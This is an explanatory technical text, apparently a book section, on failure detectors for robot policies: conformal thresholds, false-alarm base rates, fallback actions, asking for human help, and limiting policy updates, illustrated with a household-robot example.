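Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair. They set the thresholds with 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. The table shows averages over the tasks for different alarm rules. The last column gives the time of the alarm in failed runs as a share of the longest permitted run.

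| Signals required | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on false alarms for the band and the constant threshold. The researchers set this limit at between 1% and 10%, but the actual rates were 16% and 13%, probably because the guarantee covers only familiar conditions and the tests included successful runs with altered objects or positions. A separate threshold for each moment has no such guarantee, because a run has many chances to exceed it. None of the rules guarantees that a given share of failures will be caught, because the method uses no examples of failure.

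FIPER needs successful runs of each task, but a general-purpose robot will often get instructions for tasks that nobody has recorded. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector for this case, a small network that computes a failure score from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. The network is trained on both successful and failed runs. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond per decision, whereas generating ten alternative movements made the models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

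The test for unseen tasks used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Guessing gives 50%. In simulation, SAFE averaged 78% on tasks it had not trained on, against 74% for the best competing method. On a real robot with 13 tasks, three of them unseen in each test, no method exceeded 64%. The researchers think the real failures were too varied to share a recognisable pattern. The limit on false alarms also did not hold for unseen tasks in three of five sets of tests, because the calibration runs came from other tasks.

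Timing can make such detectors look better than they are. Many simulators end a run when the robot succeeds but let failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would score perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing runs of the same task at the same length.

Feldman and colleagues limit missed failures instead of false alarms. A person watches simulated runs and stops each one that looks unsafe. The robot later raises an alarm when its situation is similar enough to one where the person stopped a run, using a distance threshold set by conformal prediction. With 25 of these stopped runs, the method can guarantee a miss rate as low as 3.8%. If the robot gets into an unsafe situation on 2% of trips and the alarm misses 10% of these, the robot is unsafe without warning on 0.2% of trips. But an alarm counts as a success even if it comes just before the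 person would have stopped the robot, so the guarantee is useful only if the person stopped the runs early enough for the robot to react.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of episodes are unfamiliar in a way that matters, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only 16% of its alarms are correct, because ordinary episodes are so much more common.

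A detector's false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of its alarms that are wrong. Farid and colleagues make this error when they write that if the false positive rate is at most 5%, an alarm is wrong with probability at most 5%. Their theorem limits how often harmless conditions trigger an alarm, but the share of alarms that are wrong also depends on how common harmful shifts are.

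At 20 trips a day, the household robot in this example would raise about one false alarm a day and a correct one every five days. FIPER would do worse at the rates in the table. If 2% of trips failed, the most sensitive rule that requires both signals would raise seven alarms a day, and 5% of them would be correct. With the band, the number would fall to between three and four a day, and 8% would be correct.

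Users may ignore alarms. In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A family that did this would respond to 16% of the robot's alarms. If the family could not tell which alarms were true, the detector's effective detection rate would fall from 95% to about 15%.

The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. With 16% of alarms correct, there are 5.2 false alarms for each correct one. If the robot loses 30 seconds by slowing down after each alarm, slowing down is worthwhile as long as a real problem would cause a delay of more than about two and a half minutes. Waking somebody is much more disruptive, so the robot should need stronger evidence before it does that.

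A second check can provide this evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first and the two checks' errors were independent, 78% of the alarms raised by both would be correct. But if a reflection in a mirror causes a false alarm in the first check, it will probably cause one in the second too, unless the robot moves or uses a different sensor.

The rates also differ between homes. In a home where 30% of episodes are unfamiliar, 89% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A threshold that suits the average customer may therefore be too high for the few who need the alarms most.

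### Choosing a safer action

A robot has to do something after an alarm, even if that means standing still. Feldman and colleagues mention that a drone could hover, ask a person to take over, or return to a state known from earlier flights to be safe.

Slowing down lets the household robot continue its task. On the wet floor described earlier, it needs 51 cm to brake from 1 metre per second but only 13 cm from half that speed. At the lower speed, it also gets twice as many images for each metre it travels. Slowing down helps if the robot's view is blurred, but not if it has misunderstood its instructions and is carrying the wrong medicine to somebody.

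Stopping is safe only if the situation does not get worse while the robot waits. A robot that stops in the only doorway blocks the exit in a fire. A robot helping somebody out of a chair cannot safely freeze when they are halfway up, and one holding a pan over a lit hob may burn the food if it stops. A robot that balances on two wheels falls over if it switches off its motors.

Moving to a supposedly safer place can also cause harm. Sinha and colleagues warn that a drone with limited vision might make an emergency landing on a busy road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over, a fallback based on that error, and dragged her about six metres.

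Engineers therefore have to show that a fallback will still be possible when the alarm comes. Before each movement, the robot can check that it would be able to stop or back away safely afterwards. If it needs 51 cm to brake, it should not come within 40 cm of the stairs at full speed. The fallback should also use sensors or software unaffected by the problem that triggered the alarm, such as a bumper or laser scanner if the camera is unreliable. It has to keep people safe until help arrives, and tests in a bright laboratory are little evidence that it will do so in a dark hallway.

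### Asking a person

KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, is an early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction then selects a set of these actions that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If the set has only one action, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

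Suppose the owner says "bring me the glass". The engineers have 99 earlier instructions with known answers, and for 90 of them the model gave the right action a probability of at least 0.2. The robot therefore considers every action with a probability of 0.2 or more. If the model gives 0.55 to the water glass, 0.35 to the wine glass and 0.10 to a mug, both glasses reach 0.2, so the robot asks which one the owner meant. If the model gives 0.9 to the water glass, the robot fetches it.

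The guarantee holds only if new instructions come from the same distribution as the 99 and the person answers correctly. In a family that calls every cup a glass, the right action may get a probability of 0.1, so the robot brings the wrong thing without asking. The method deals only with uncertainty about what to do, so it does not help the robot notice that the glass is slipping from its hand.

A remote operator can help when nobody at home can, but the robot has to stay safe until the operator responds. If 1,000 robots each made 20 trips a day and called an operator after every alarm in the example above, they would make 1,180 calls a day. At two minutes each, the calls would take 39 hours, which is enough work for five operators on eight-hour shifts if the calls were evenly spaced. After a power cut, many robots would call at once and have to wait, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

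### What retraining changes

Alarms and failures also show the manufacturer which data its robot lacks. Retraining on these data reduces the mismatch between the training homes and the customers' homes. Sinha and colleagues caution that adding everything the fleet records to the training data may not help much with extremely rare failures, and that robots cannot store it all. Saving only the minutes before an accident is not enough, because a component can make many mistakes before one of them causes an accident.

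If the robot stops after every alarm, the manufacturer never learns which trips would have succeeded anyway, so it cannot measure the false alarm rate. The manufacturer could let the robot ignore a random tenth of alarms in situations where a failure would do no harm, such as carrying a towel through an empty room.

After each retraining, the manufacturer has to repeat its tests of the policy and recalibrate the detectors, which were calibrated for the old policy. It has to do this when it has the fewest runs of the new one. Farid and colleagues' bound is for one specific policy, and FIPER uses the internal features of the policy it monitors. *SAFE* had to train separate detectors for two versions of the same model built for different robots, because their internal features differed.

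### Limiting how far an update can go

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, propose using data from an old, safe policy to decide how much of a new policy's behaviour to allow. The robot knows how likely each policy was to choose each action, even if it does not know how the world will respond. In a situation x, the combined policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

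min( π_new(a|x), β · π_safe(a|x) )

A small β gives the old policy and a large β gives the new one. At values in between, the new policy can make an action more likely than before, but only up to a limit.

Suppose that when the household robot meets somebody in the hallway, the old policy goes ahead 10% of the time and otherwise waits, while the new policy goes ahead 80% of the time. In the old records, going ahead forced the person to step back in 10% of cases, and waiting never did. The risk of forcing someone to step back is therefore 1% under the old policy and 8% under the new one, and the manufacturer accepts up to 4%. The robot goes ahead in 33% of encounters with β = 1 and in 67% with β = 4. With β = 1.33, it goes ahead in 40%, which gives a risk of 4%.

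The engineers can estimate the risk of each of these policies by importance weighting, without trying it out. For β = 1.33, a record of going ahead gets the weight 40%/10%, or 4, and a record of waiting gets 60%/90%, or 0.67. To allow for the next, unknown encounter, the method adds an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and weight. With 10,000 old records, this raises the estimate from 4% to 4.04%, so β has to be slightly smaller. With 100 records, it raises the estimate to 7.7%. The search starts with a small β, increases it, and stops before the estimate first exceeds 4%.

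Prinster and colleagues prove that the average risk of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where α is the accepted risk, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. For α = 4%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the limit is about 5%. For an accepted risk of one in 1,000, the same ε gives a limit of 1.1%, eleven times the target. Even with a perfect record, the imaginary encounter alone would then require about 4,000 old records at a weight of 4.

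The theorem assumes that the old policy's risk is within the accepted level, that situations keep arising with the same frequencies, and that the weights are exact. After several updates, exact weights take too long to compute, so the researchers approximate them.

None of the main experiments used a physical robot. In one, a program chose which data to learn from in three datasets, including one on robot arm movements. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the target of 20%, and the program sometimes learned more accurately than it did without the limit. In another, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without the limit, over 80% of its proposals were soon unusable. Limits above 60% slightly improved the final results by avoiding wasted attempts. These experiments support the claim that the method can control risk, but at levels far higher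 than anyone would accept for collisions.

The method would be hard to apply to current robots for two further reasons. It needs the probability of each action, which diffusion policies and flow-based models such as π0 do not directly provide. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, but the guarantee would then depend on that estimate. A trip also consists of many actions, whose ratios multiply. If the new policy makes each of 100 actions 10% more likely, the trip gets a weight of almost 14,000, so a few old trips would dominate the estimate.

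The method also assumes that only the robot's behaviour changes. Residents who are used to a robot that waits may step into the hallway without looking. If going ahead then forces somebody back in 15% of cases instead of 10%, the risk is 6% rather than the calculated 4%. The old records cannot show this change.
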